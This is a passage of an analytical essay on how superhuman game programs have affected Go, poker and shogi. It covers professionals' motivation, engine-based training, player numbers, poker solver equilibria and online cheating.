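Lee Sedol, the South Korean professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired in November 2019 at the age of 36 and gave AI as a reason. Other leading players kept playing, and some say engines gave them more to work towards. Go has also become less popular in South Korea and Japan, but that decline began long before any program could beat a professional.

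### Lee Sedol's reasons

Lee recalls in *8 years later* (2024) that he expected to beat AlphaGo easily. On a television show in June 2020, he said his one win against AlphaGo was luck and that the program had influenced his decision to retire, according to Kim Seul-gi's *Lee Sedol*. When he retired, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat.

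By August 2026 he was giving a different reason. He told Yeon (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* ("A Go life shaken by AlphaGo"), that he had wanted to advance the technique of the game, show others the way and inspire them. Once professionals had to study AI and follow it, he no longer saw how he could do that, and the job lost its meaning. He had learned Go as an art, which to him meant it had no right answers, and now players studied from an answer sheet. He also told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in Matovic's *Article*, 2026, a forum thread about her feature).

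The reason Lee gave in 2019 was about rank, and the one he gave in 2026 was about discovery. A player who cares about rank among people can carry on after losing to a machine, as Kasparov did for eight years, but one who wants to find ideas that nobody has had before is competing with machines even in tournaments between people. Few players ever had that ambition, so Lee's later reason probably applies only to a handful at the top.

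Lee's age may also have contributed to his retirement. Choi and colleagues found that professionals under 27 gained the most from engines, and Lee was nearly 34 when the first strong public engine appeared. He might have retired around then anyway. He also told Yeon that he would play AlphaGo again if he could go back to 2016, because it was an honour to be the first, and that his only regret was preparing so little.

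Lee is more positive about engines as teachers. At an event held by the AI company Enhans in March 2026, he said that AI could make Go easier to take up, as Kim Hyun-dong reports in *Can't stop AI in Go*. In September he said that a professional who understood even three in ten engine moves could be a top player, according to Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* ("AI's advance since AlphaGo"). This is consistent with his complaint about art, since an answer sheet can help learners even if it leaves pioneers with nothing to do. But he had some reason to be positive, since he wrote his 2024 recollections for Google, which owns DeepMind, and the company that hosted him in March sells AI.

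Lee also told the September audience that after several years of studying AI, professionals had begun to play a human style of Go again. Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* gives nearly the opposite account, in which players copy the engine's moves even when they don't understand the reasons for them. The figures on corner sequences can't settle this, because they end in 2021 and Lee may be describing something more recent.

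### Professionals who found a reason to continue

One of the strongest male professionals told Michelle Kim that with AI around he can't be arrogant, and that it "gives me a reason to keep improving", according to the excerpts in Matovic's thread. Shin Jin-seo seems to feel something similar. After beating KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, he said that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap, as Kim Eun-young (2026) reports in *신진서 "AI를 이긴 것이 아니라…* ("Shin Jin-seo: 'I didn't beat AI'"). Shin measures himself against AI, although Lee had taken the existence of an unbeatable opponent as a reason to stop.

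Other professionals are less enthusiastic but have not lost interest. Lee Chang-ho, who dominated Go before Lee Sedol, said in May 2026 that seeing the correct move is different from understanding how to reach it, and that the player still has to develop that understanding alone (UNIST, *Beyond the Answer*). A leading woman professional told Michelle Kim that studying with AI was more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move.

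These interviews are weak evidence about professionals as a group, because journalists mostly talk to famous players who are still active, not to someone who gave up at 25 because of engines. Comparing the ages at which professionals retired before and after 2016 would be better evidence.

### Fewer schools and an ageing audience

Children's Go classes in Korea were already declining before AlphaGo played Lee. Their number fell from more than 1,000 in the early 1990s to only 300 by 2014, according to Kim Baromi's *아동바둑교실 침체원인과 활성화 방안 연구* ("Why children's Go classes are stagnating and how to revive them", 2014). Superhuman engines did not cause this decline, because no program could yet beat a professional in an even game.

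There were fewer children to teach. South Korea recorded about 769,000 births in 1983 and 435,000 in 2005, a fall of 43%. If the number of classes had fallen in proportion, about 570 of the 1,000 would have survived, so roughly 270 more closed than the drop in births explains. Computer games and other after-school lessons are likely reasons for the extra closures, but some classes may also have merged.

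Lee writes in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match. That is plausible, since the match drew national attention, but he gives no figures. Interest also rose after *The Glory*, a Netflix drama whose heroine plays Go as part of a plan for revenge. In the first weeks after its release at the end of 2022, sales of Go products at the online shop Gmarket were 134% higher than a year earlier, and sales of Go books were up 67%, according to Asia Economy's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*. Universities also asked for lectures. However, some of the people who bought Go sets may have stopped playing within a few months.

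Player counts are too rough to show what has happened since. The International Go Federation surveyed its national associations for its *Go Population Survey* (2016) in February 2016, a month before the match, but it asked for their best estimates where they had no data, so the survey is not a good baseline. *Go player statistics*, a forum thread, gives 2 million players in South Korea and 10 million in China, with another 6 million and 20 million respectively who know the rules but don't play. These are single estimates, so they don't show whether player numbers rose or fell in either country.

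The same thread has more informative figures for Japan, from a Japan Productivity Center survey that a member posted in 2018 or later. Only 1.9% of people played Go, although 4.4% wanted to play or learn. Of the players, 48.8% were in their seventies and only 3.2% in their fifties. Those in their fifties were students in the 1980s, so engines can't be why so few of them learned the game when young. Some may come back to it when they retire, but only 13.2% of players were in their sixties. Players in their twenties and thirties together made up a larger share, 21.2%, possibly because many of them grew up with *Hikaru no Go*, a popular comic about a boy who plays Go.

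An audience this old will shrink with or without engines. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional organisation, announced in October 2026 that its Go centre in Yurakucho, in central Tokyo, would close in February 2027. Its notice, *有楽町囲碁センター 営業終了のお知らせ* ("Closure of the Yurakucho Go Centre"), mentions only "various circumstances", which could mean a lack of customers or the rent. In Seoul, older players have lost places to play for reasons unrelated to AI. *오락제한에 따른 도심 내 공원공간의 사회적 기능 변화*, a study of Tapgol Park, where many of them used to gather, describes how bans on board games in public parks changed the way older people use the parks.

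Professional Go in South Korea has come to depend on state funding. In 2018 parliament passed a law to support the game, initiated by Cho Hun-hyun, a former champion who had become a member. Jeong (2026), in *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입* ("30 billion won of state money for Go in nine years"), reports that the government gave the professional and amateur associations 26.15 billion won from 2019 to 2026, or about 3.3 billion a year. The money was welcome because corporate sponsors were withdrawing, but it has not been reliable. The government cut it by 60% in 2024, while cutting subsidies generally, and raised it to a record 3.9 billion won the next year. Jeong also reports that officials split the money almost equally between the associations without clear criteria and did little to check what it achieved.

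Sponsors may have left because Go's audience is old, or because the best player is no longer human. The second explanation is less convincing now that a match against a machine has attracted new money. In *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz that wealthy Korean fans paid for Shin's match against KataGo, including a cash prize and a car, and plan to hold such a match every year. Morse adds that online games in which professionals get a two-stone start against an engine are also popular, although the engine wins about 90% of them.

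### From the teacher's house to the home computer

Before engines, a talented child needed access to stronger players. Lee Chang-ho started Go at six, became Cho Hun-hyun's pupil three years later and turned professional at 11, according to Asia Economy. Pupils like him often lived in their teacher's house. Established professionals met in study groups to review recent games and work out new openings, so a player outside the best groups heard about new ideas late.

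Today a professional can do most of this at home with KataGo. Earlier engines gave only a win rate, but KataGo also estimates the lead in points, which is how people judge a game. Morse says this makes KataGo much more useful for study. He tells Lantz that he forms a theory, for example that a certain exchange of moves would gain half a point, and enters it. If KataGo estimates that the exchange loses three points, he tries to work out why and adjusts the theory. He says that in the past he would have had to take a stronger player's word for it.

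According to Jang, professionals used to rest or look through game records the day before a match, but now they practise against engines until shortly before it begins. Morse thinks openings now require less rote learning because professionals study the principles behind an engine's openings instead of long exact sequences. This view is hard to reconcile with how few corner sequences professionals now use, although they could rely on a small set of sequences and still think harder about when to stop following them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that even top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves.

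People disagree about whether AI has narrowed the gap between players. Michelle Kim, in an excerpt in Matovic's thread, claims that it has, by helping everyone perfect their openings. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that the gap has widened because the best players make better use of AI, according to 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) ("Lee Sedol, ten years after the AlphaGo match").

Both could be right. Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals improved their openings slightly more than stronger ones, but the whole improvement was worth less than a point. If the best players understand better how to continue after the opening, they could gain more over weaker players in the rest of the game than they lost in the opening. Lee's main example is Shin, who he says is now so much stronger that Lee would need a head start. This is weak evidence about engines, because Lee has been retired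 for seven years and Shin may just be exceptionally gifted.

### Women and players outside the main centres

The old system of training excluded many people, particularly women. Girls were less likely to be taken in by a master or invited to a strong study group, but anyone with a computer can train with an engine. Michelle Kim writes that AI has "supercharged" women's training. She also writes that women have gained confidence by checking leading men's games with an engine and finding that these players often make mistakes. "Now, I know that they make mistakes," one woman professional told her.

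The result most often offered as evidence is from 2022, when Choi Jeong, then the top woman player, became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, according to Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. One player's run in one event doesn't establish a trend, and a woman had beaten the best men before. Rui Naiwei, who had no engine to help her train, defeated Lee Chang-ho and Cho Hun-hyun in 2000 to win the Guksu, one of Korea's oldest titles.

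Chess gives another reason for caution. A member of Matovic's forum points out that the gap between men and women in chess doesn't seem to have closed, although chess players have had strong engines for much longer. Another replies that elite Go teaching may have been harder for women to get into, giving them more to gain from an alternative. This explanation is sensible and could be tested by comparing women's ratings with men's before and after 2017, and checking whether women without a strong teacher gained most.

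For players far from East Asia, the evidence is mainly personal experience. Morse told Lantz that he would once have had to move to Asia to find enough strong players to answer his questions, but he can now get answers from KataGo at home. He adds that even Korea has a limited number of top professionals to ask. But access to an engine doesn't guarantee equal progress. Japanese professionals could download the same programs as Korean and Chinese professionals, yet they improved less.

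### How amateurs use the answer sheet

Morse took up Go after AlphaGo's match with Lee but before strong engines were public. He would review a lost game, guess which move was the mistake and try something else next time, without knowing whether it was better. He says weak players today look up the engine's move and state confidently that it was right. Those who think of Go as an answer sheet also get frustrated when they can't find the answers. He advises weak players to ignore the engine or use it only when they feel like it.

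Stronger amateurs seem to learn more from reviewing games with an engine. One of them, commenting on Henrik Karlsson's website, warns against judging serious players by the beginners who post engine reviews online. The commenter cites the professional Michael Redmond, who explores the engine's alternatives at length and relates them to similar positions from his own experience. This matches the chess experiment with the help button, in which people learned more when they had to commit to a move before seeing the engine's.

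Many amateurs use engines during their games. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (Nuñez, 2026) describes teaching at an online Go school from 2020, where the teachers noticed that some pupils were playing better than the teachers could. Nuñez estimates that about half the pupils had used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually, although the school's league had no ratings or prizes. Nuñez calls the evidence anecdotal. It comes from one school and rests partly on the teachers' judgement of which games looked too good, though some pupils did confess.

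Pupils who used an engine during games did so mostly out of curiosity and laziness. A pupil would start a normal game, get stuck on a hard move and glance at a second screen where the engine was already running. Others were afraid of looking incompetent, and some allowed themselves only moves that lost fewer than a set number of points by the engine's count. They generally felt that they were still in control and improving. Nuñez disagrees, and compares them with mathematics students who memorise proofs and exercises, then struggle in an exam of simple but unfamiliar questions.

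Nuñez says cheating is easier to get away with in Go than on the big chess sites because Go organisers seldom punish anyone. In 2018 the referee of an online European team event banned a player for using an engine, but his team appealed and he was cleared. Nuñez believes organisers learned from the case not to bother. Online Go was not entirely honest before engines either. One reader remembers middling players who would suddenly play like experts, perhaps because a stronger friend had taken over.

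Requiring players to turn on a camera seems to have stopped most of the cheating in important online tournaments during the pandemic, even though a determined cheat could easily have got around it. Nuñez thinks this worked because most people who use an engine do so on impulse and won't make an effort to cheat. Players in important tournaments may also have been more honest to begin with, and nobody tested the effect of cameras by running the same event with and without them.

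## Poker: solvers in a game played for money

Professionals who study poker with a computer want to win money from particular people, and the best play against one opponent may be poor against another. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game, each player has two hidden cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. Players bet in several rounds, and anyone who won't match a bet must fold, or give up the hand. A player with bad cards can therefore win by bluffing, or betting as if the cards were good.

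Unlike the value of a good chess move, the value of a bluff depends on how often a player makes it, as Facebook AI (2019) explains in its account of the poker program Pluribus. Opponents soon stop calling the bets of someone who never bluffs, and they readily call someone who always does. The best play is to bluff sometimes, at random, but it is hard to know how often.

### How often to bluff

Suppose the pot holds $100 after the last card, and one player bets another $100. The bettor has either the best hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand is middling, so calling (matching the bet) wins only against a bluff. A correct call wins $200 and a wrong one loses $100. If a share x of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

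200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100 dollars.

This is zero when x is one third. The opponent should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often. At one third, folding and calling are equally good, so the opponent can't take advantage of the bettor. The opponent should call half the time, because a bluff risks $100 to win $100 and so makes money if the opponent folds more than half the time.

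For a bet of b times the pot, the right share of bluffs is b/(1 + 2b). That is 8% for a bet of one tenth of the pot, 40% for twice the pot and 48% for ten times the pot. A larger share of bigger bets can be bluffs because bigger bets give the opponent worse odds.

### How a solver finds the mix

Solvers find such proportions by playing against themselves and tracking regret, which is how much more a different choice would have gained. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the program plays rock, its copy plays paper, and the program loses a point. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a point, so the program records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it chooses in proportion to these totals, playing paper with a probability of one third and scissors with a probability of two thirds. Its copy adjusts in the same way. Over many rounds, the average of the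 program's strategies approaches the equilibrium of one third for each choice.

For every decision in a simulated poker hand, the program works out what other actions would have earned. It can do this because its opponent is a copy of itself, so it can compute how the opponent would reply. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit hold'em at 10^161. That is far too many to store, so programs treat similar hands as identical and consider only a few bet sizes.

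Because cards are hidden, a poker program also can't solve one situation in isolation, the way a chess engine can solve an endgame. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which only the first player sees how a coin landed. The first player may sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it shows heads and losing 50 cents if it shows tails. Otherwise the second player guesses, winning a dollar from the first if right and paying a dollar if wrong. The second player should guess heads a quarter of the time. If selling instead gained 50 cents on tails and lost 50 cents on heads, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time, although the rules for guessing would be the same. Likewise, the right response to a bet in poker depends on what else the bettor could have done earlier in the hand.

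This method is proven to reach equilibrium only with two players. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the method failed to reach equilibrium in a simplified three-player game. With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose, because each player may be following a different equilibrium.

PioSOLVER, a program that went on sale in 2015, recommends how often to take each action. Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker* quotes a description of the professional Jason Koon looking up an ace and a queen of different suits. The solver recommended making no bet 39% of the time, betting 30% of the pot 51% of the time and betting 70% of the pot otherwise, but gave no reasons. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls such programs "silent oracles". Club chess players also get recommendations without reasons from engines, but they have to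 understand one move rather than a whole set of frequencies.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In 2015, four professionals who specialized in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em comfortably beat Claudico, a leading program from Carnegie Mellon University, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Less than two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Libratus, from the same university, beat four top professionals over 20 days. The table gives each program's margin in units of the big blind, a forced bet.

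| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four specialists, one at a time | 80,000 | −9.2 big blinds |
| DeepStack, reported in 2017 | Professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | +48.6 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four top professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | +14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a table with one program | 10,000 | about +5 |
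| Pluribus, 2019 | One professional at a table with five copies | 15,000 | +2.3 |

Libratus won even though the professionals could study its play between sessions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brown recalling that each evening his team gave the professionals a log of the cards the program had held in every hand. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* notes that Libratus faced stronger professionals.

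The DeepStack match also shows how little players can learn from their results alone. Its margin of error was 22 big blinds per 100 hands before an adjustment for luck and 4 afterwards, according to *DeepStack* (2017). After 45,000 such hands, a professional with an advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands might still be unable to tell from their winnings whether the advantage was real, but with a solver they can find a mistake the same evening they make it.

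The evidence that Pluribus is superhuman at six-player poker is weaker. If it were only good enough to break even against the five professionals, it would still do this well about one time in 50. In the other format, Darren Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of the game, lost only 0.5, with a standard error of 1.0, so he may have been Pluribus's equal. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives a larger average loss of 3.2, which matches the average for Elias and Ferguson alone.

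*Playing the Player* (2025) objects that the professionals risked none of their own money, so they may have tried wild plays they would avoid in a normal game. But Facebook AI divided $50,000 among them according to their results, which gave them some reason to play well.

### What professionals changed

Brown says all professionals now train with such programs, and that one of the main things they learned from Libratus was the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. They had usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot. Strong players associated bigger bets with bad players, who make them for no good reason. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Almost half the bets of that size can be bluffs, and opponents with the second-best possible hand spent minutes deciding whether to call. Brown says overbets have since become much more popular at high stakes.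 Koon also learned from his solver to make very small bets, down to a tenth of the pot.

Programs have overturned some of the professionals' rules and confirmed others. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes their success with the "donk bet", which players had considered an amateur's move. In a donk bet, a player who only called in one round bets first in the next. The program Pluribus also tried entering hands by calling the big blind instead of raising, but mostly stopped during training, as human experts would have advised.

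Professionals memorise the solver's recommendations for simple, common situations and look for general lessons in the rest. Liv Boeree, a former professional, told Scientific American that players who refused to work with solvers mostly "got left behind". Even players who know how often they should take each action find it hard to do so. Elias said after playing Pluribus that most people can't mix their actions perfectly at random.

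The evidence for poker is nearly all testimony, with no long record of graded play like the one for Go. Players who fold don't show their cards, so an outsider can't tell whether they folded correctly. A researcher also can't mark a single bet as a mistake if the solver would make it 10% of the time. Hirose (2025), an undergraduate thesis, compares betting in more than 8,000 of its author's online hands with a solver's frequencies, but such a sample can't show how professionals changed over the years. Winnings wouldn't show this either, because, like Elo ratings, they measure players only against one another.

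The new bet sizes are easy to see and probably came from solvers. Professionals likely play closer to equilibrium now, but how much closer is unknown. Some of the improvement may also have come from experience.

### Leaving the equilibrium on purpose

A player who knows the equilibrium can often earn more by departing from it. In the $100 example, suppose the bettor has the best hand two thirds of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and bets every time. This earns an average of $100 a hand, counting the pot, however often the opponent calls. Now suppose the opponent calls 80% of the time instead of half. The bettor should stop bluffing. Each strong hand then earns

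0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180,

and the weak hands earn nothing, which averages $120. But if the opponent notices and starts folding to every bet, the average drops to $67.

The equilibrium strategy is therefore safe, but a player who uses it against this opponent misses out on $20 a hand. The game designer Frank Lantz says that anyone who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist is playing badly. Some teachers advise starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after observing the other players for a while. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, told Scientific American that he would adjust less against people he considered as good as himself, since they are more likely to notice and counter.

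People are still better than the best-known programs at reading opponents, partly because researchers built those programs without that ability. Pluribus, for example, doesn't adapt to the people at its table. People may lose this advantage, since *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program trained to find and exploit weak play over many hands. The paper also suggests that similar tools could teach people to do the same.

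### Live poker

Live poker grew during the years when solvers spread. The Main Event of the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, which costs $10,000 to enter, had a record 8,773 entries in 2006, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP Main Event officially 3rd-largest in history* (2025). Entries were down to 6,865 in 2011 (WSOP, 2011), but they passed 10,000 in 2023 and reached a new record of 10,112 in 2024. They then fell to 9,735 in 2025 and 9,208 in 2026. The long-term growth is a little less impressive than it looks, because the fee was already $10,000 in 2006 and is now much cheaper after inflation.

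Nobody has established why the last two fields were smaller. Lux (2026) suggests three possible causes in *Why Did the WSOP Main Event Not Reach 10,000 Entrants?*: travel restrictions, political tension and the football World Cup, which overlapped with most of the series. In six of eight comparable events, fewer foreigners finished in the top 100 than in 2023, which fits the first two explanations. Entries to the cheaper $1,000 Mini Main Event still rose in 2026, to 12,560, according to *Daisuke Ogita Captures Event #72* (Barredo, 2026).

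Entries across all World Series of Poker events more than tripled, from 75,672 in 2011 to 246,960 in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from Casino Vendors' *The 56th annual World Series of Poker sets new records*, 2025). The number of people grew by less, because one person can enter many events and the series expanded from 58 events in 2011 to at least 89 in 2025.

Nevada's casinos show a similar pattern. Their poker revenue fell from $168.0 million in 2007 to $117.8 million in 2016, recovered to $143.1 million in 2019 and, after the pandemic closures, reached $228.9 million in 2023, according to *Nevada Poker* by the UNLV Center for Gaming Research. Prices rose by almost half between 2007 and 2023, so revenue in 2023 was slightly lower than in 2007 after adjusting for inflation. Even so, revenue fell before solvers were common and rose afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if solvers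 were driving people out of card rooms.

### Online poker and the law

Legal changes make the online figures harder to interpret. Average peak traffic at PokerStars, the largest site, rose from 9,713 players in October 2006 to 45,249 in the week ending 15 April 2011, according to a submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly that relied on Wikipedia. On 15 April, which players call Black Friday, US prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two rivals and seized the sites' web addresses. Most Americans lost access to the big international sites, and only a few states later licensed sites of their own.

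Growth had already slowed in some places. Mintel (2009) found that British online poker stagnated in 2008 and expected it to shrink by 7% in 2009. Almost a third of players said the recession had changed their habits.

Worldwide, the average number of people in online cash games fell from 51,677 in April 2013 to 41,139 two years later. Card Player's *Smaller Online Poker Player Pools Show Global Market Slowdown* (2015) attributes the decline to the division of players into separate national pools, especially the closed-off American one. Smaller pools make it harder to find a game at a given hour and stake. GGB News' *Global Online Poker Continues Fall* describes the same decline in 2014. Solvers can't have caused much of the decline, because PioSOLVER reached the market only at the end of this period and Libratus came two years after that.

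The pandemic brought people back in 2020, but it is unclear whether online poker is now larger than in 2013. VIP-Grinders' *Online Poker Traffic Report August 2026* (2026) lists GGPoker as the leading network, with an average of 9,567 occupied cash-game seats and 576,212 tournament entries a day. These figures aren't comparable with the older totals, because those covered all sites and one person can occupy several seats. VIP-Grinders also earns money by referring players to poker sites. PokerNews' *PokerStars on FanDuel Bucks Trend as US Online Poker Market Stagnates* (2026) reports that one US operator is growing largely at the expense of the others.

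### Bots and forbidden help

Online players can lose money to a program without knowing it. Some opponents are bots that play on their own, and others are people who consult a solver during a hand, which sites call real-time assistance and forbid. The magazine Card Player calls AI "both a companion and a formidable threat" for players, since the programs they study with can also be used against them.

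Chess sites face similar cheating, but luck makes it harder to spot in poker. A cheat with a solver still loses many hands, and an honest player on a lucky run can win for weeks. Sites therefore need thousands of hands to recognise a suspiciously accurate mix of bets and folds. Honest players can't see most of their opponents' cards, so they mostly have to trust the site to catch cheats.

Distrust may be one reason why live poker has done better than online poker, since a person sitting at a casino table can't easily consult a program. The closed American market is another reason, and no figures separate the two effects. No one knows how common forbidden help is, because sites can count only the accounts they catch.

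### Whether losing players leave

Poker players win only what others lose, and the house takes a fee, so most players must lose over time. If solvers make professionals better, amateurs may lose faster and give up sooner. Someone who deposits $200 and plays with a $1 big blind can play about 4,000 hands if they lose 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but only about 2,000 if they lose 10. Professionals would then have fewer people to win from, and some would have to leave too.

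The trade publication iGB Affiliate's *The revival* describes this sequence, with recreational players leaving first and professionals following. But it gives no data, and it attributes the start of the decline to Black Friday. The growth of live poker is evidence against a large effect of solvers, but it doesn't rule out a large effect online, where professionals can play several tables at once and amateurs meet them more often.

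Equilibrium play may also cost amateurs less than one might expect. In the bluffing example, an opponent who called too often lost nothing extra to a bettor who stuck to the equilibrium, but lost $20 more a hand to one who departed from it. However, amateurs make other mistakes that lose them money against any good player, and solvers also help professionals recognise which mistakes to exploit.

Poker sites could use their own records to check whether new customers lost their deposits faster after 2015 than before, and whether those who lost fastest were the first to leave. But access to solvers is only one difference between the two periods.

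Boeree, who retired in 2019, said solvers took "a little bit of the magic out of the game" for her. But she pointed out that poker had boomed since the pandemic, so solvers clearly had not killed it.

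## Shogi, draughts and backgammon

Chess and live poker grew after programs overtook the experts, while Go kept losing players in Japan and South Korea. Shogi, draughts and backgammon have been studied less, but they help show how widely the pattern in chess applies. Shogi is the closest match for Go, because programs became superhuman at the two games within about two years of each other and player numbers for both in Japan come from the same survey.

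### When shogi professionals began to copy programs

Shogi programs caught up gradually. In the 2011 season the program Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion who was then president of the Japan Shogi Association. In spring 2013 five professionals played five programs; they won one game, drew one and lost three. One of the three who lost was Hiroyuki Miura, a member of the top league. His opponent, GPS Shogi, had won the 2012 computer championship running on about 800 computers. In *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected the choice of openings in official games"), Noboru Kosaku calls 2013 the watershed. The series between professionals and programs ended in 2017 after Ponanza beat Satō twice, and people and programs no longer play such matches on equal terms.

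Kosaku, a strong amateur, counted the openings in every official professional shogi game from April 2011 to March 2022. Until about 2015, programs had little effect on professionals' openings, because most programs had learned from professionals' games and played the same openings. In May 2017 a new version of Ponanza twice won with *gangi*, a centuries-old formation that professionals had largely given up. Professionals used it in 23 games in the year before April 2017 and in 120 the year after.

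| Opening | 2011 | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagura (a fortress around the king) | 212 | 327 | 127 | 408 |
| Side pawn capture | 284 | 377 | 169 | 94 |
| Double wing attack | 118 | 212 | 249 | 435 |
| All ranging-rook openings | 1,233 | 1,100 | 1,221 | 1,093 |
| All official games | 2,379 | 2,666 | 2,728 | 2,721 |

(Each year runs from April to March.)

Yagura recovered after 2018, but in a different form. Both players used to finish their fortresses before fighting. Now the second player often attacks at once and leaves the king on its starting square, which older textbooks called dangerous.

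Kosaku's counts also give a rough measure of opening diversity. The effective number of openings across his nine main categories was 8.0 in 2011, 8.3 in 2016 and 7.3 in 2021. This narrowing is mild compared with the collapse in the variety of Go's corner sequences. But the categories are very broad, and professionals could be playing far fewer variations within each one.

Professionals have also kept playing ranging-rook openings, in which a player moves the rook sideways early in the game, even though this lowers the player's evaluation by 100 to 200 points in several engines. For scale, *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation*, a documentary translated at the University of Virginia, explains that a player more than 2,000 points ahead on the engine score shown in a title-match broadcast is expected to win.

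Ranging rook fell from 52% of all games in 2011 to 40% in 2021, though Kosaku writes that it has not declined much. About half of the drop came by 2014, before he sees a clear influence from engines. He suggests that the opening survives because it leads to longer games, which give people more chances to recover from a slightly worse position. In 2021 Fujii's games without a ranging rook averaged between 95 and 108 moves, depending on the opening, while those of the ranging-rook specialist Tatsuya Sugai averaged between 106 and 146. Kosaku didn't count comebacks, so these averages don't show that players recover more often in longer games.

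A player interviewed by Keio University gives a similar reason for still playing the side pawn capture, an opening that engines have made unfashionable. The player says a highly rated opening is no use to someone who then makes mistakes in it, and so prefers positions that suit their own style.

### Sota Fujii

Sota Fujii was 14 when he won his 29th official game in a row in June 2017. The Japan Times (2017) linked this record to the use of AI in training. At 20 he became the youngest player to hold the Meijin title and held seven of the eight major titles at once, according to Japan Today.

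The Foreign Press Center Japan reports that Fujii began to improve markedly about a year before his winning streak, when he started studying with programs. In an interview with the journalist Arata Kitano, he discussed software that scores each position numerically. But a gifted 13-year-old would probably have improved quickly anyway, and his rivals could use similar programs, so access to an engine can't explain why he beat them, though he may have used it better than they did. Nippon.com's *Fujii Sōta* argues that his main strengths came from training unrelated to AI and that he would have been exceptional without it.

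Yamamura and Hayashi studied professionals as a group in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) and found that AI reduced the effect of innate ability on differences in results among players of the same age. Yet by 2018–2019 the professionals' results had split into two clusters, one strong and one weak. Yamamura and Hayashi conclude that success now depends more on using AI well than on innate ability. They measured the share of games won, which, like a rating, can't show whether professionals as a whole improved.

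They also report that professionals now retire earlier than ever. This is weak evidence of lost motivation, since shogi's rules eventually force out players with poor results. Older players may have fallen behind without wanting to stop.

The shogi professional Shuji Sato said in 1996 that he could only pray that programs never beat professionals, because demand for professionals would then disappear. According to Yamamura and Hayashi, AI instead increased demand for professional games. They mention a tournament in which professionals and programs played as teams. Fujii's rise to fame at nearly the same time is another likely cause of the increase.

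### Shogi and Go in the same survey

The Japan Productivity Center asks people aged 15 to 79 each year which leisure activities they took part in at least once.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played shogi | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Want to play shogi | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Played Go | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Want to play Go | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

These figures come from *レジャー白書2024（速報版）* (2024), *レジャー白書2025（速報版）* (2025) and *レジャー白書2026（速報版）* (2026), the preliminary reports of the centre's Leisure White Paper. The declines are too small to mean much, because with about 3,300 respondents the margin of error for shogi is roughly 0.7 percentage points, and the 2025 figure for Go represents only about 33 people.

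The survey estimated that there were 13 million shogi players and 6.4 million Go players in 2009, according to the forum post *Sharp rise in go popularity in Japan* (Fairbairn, 2010). The 2025 percentages correspond to about 4 million and 1 million. Shogi has therefore lost about two thirds of its players and Go about 85%. Shogi had about twice as many players as Go in 2009 and now has about four times as many.

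Survey figures from before 2009 aren't comparable with later ones, because the survey moved to the internet that year. Its 2008 estimate was only 2.5 million Go players. Fairbairn thought the jump after that came from people discovering free online play, but the new survey method is a simpler explanation for an increase that large.

Superhuman programs can't be the whole reason for the decline since 2009, because they arrived about halfway through the period. The Foreign Press Center Japan was already describing shogi's popularity as declining when Fujii's streak revived interest in 2017. Japanese people have also cut back on leisure generally, from an average of 12.3 activities a year in 2019 to 10.0 in 2025, although both games have declined much more.

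Shogi has done better than Go, which shows that losing to a machine doesn't determine what happens to a game. Fujii's influence and the older age of Go's followers may explain some of the difference, but figures for only the start and end of the period can't show when shogi pulled ahead. Shogi has also done well online. In 2018, the Government of Japan reported that people were playing more than 250,000 games a day on the app Shogi Wars, a figure from the company behind the app. More people want to play Go (2.6%) than do (1.0%), so its problem isn't only a lack of interest.

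### Draughts and the drawn game

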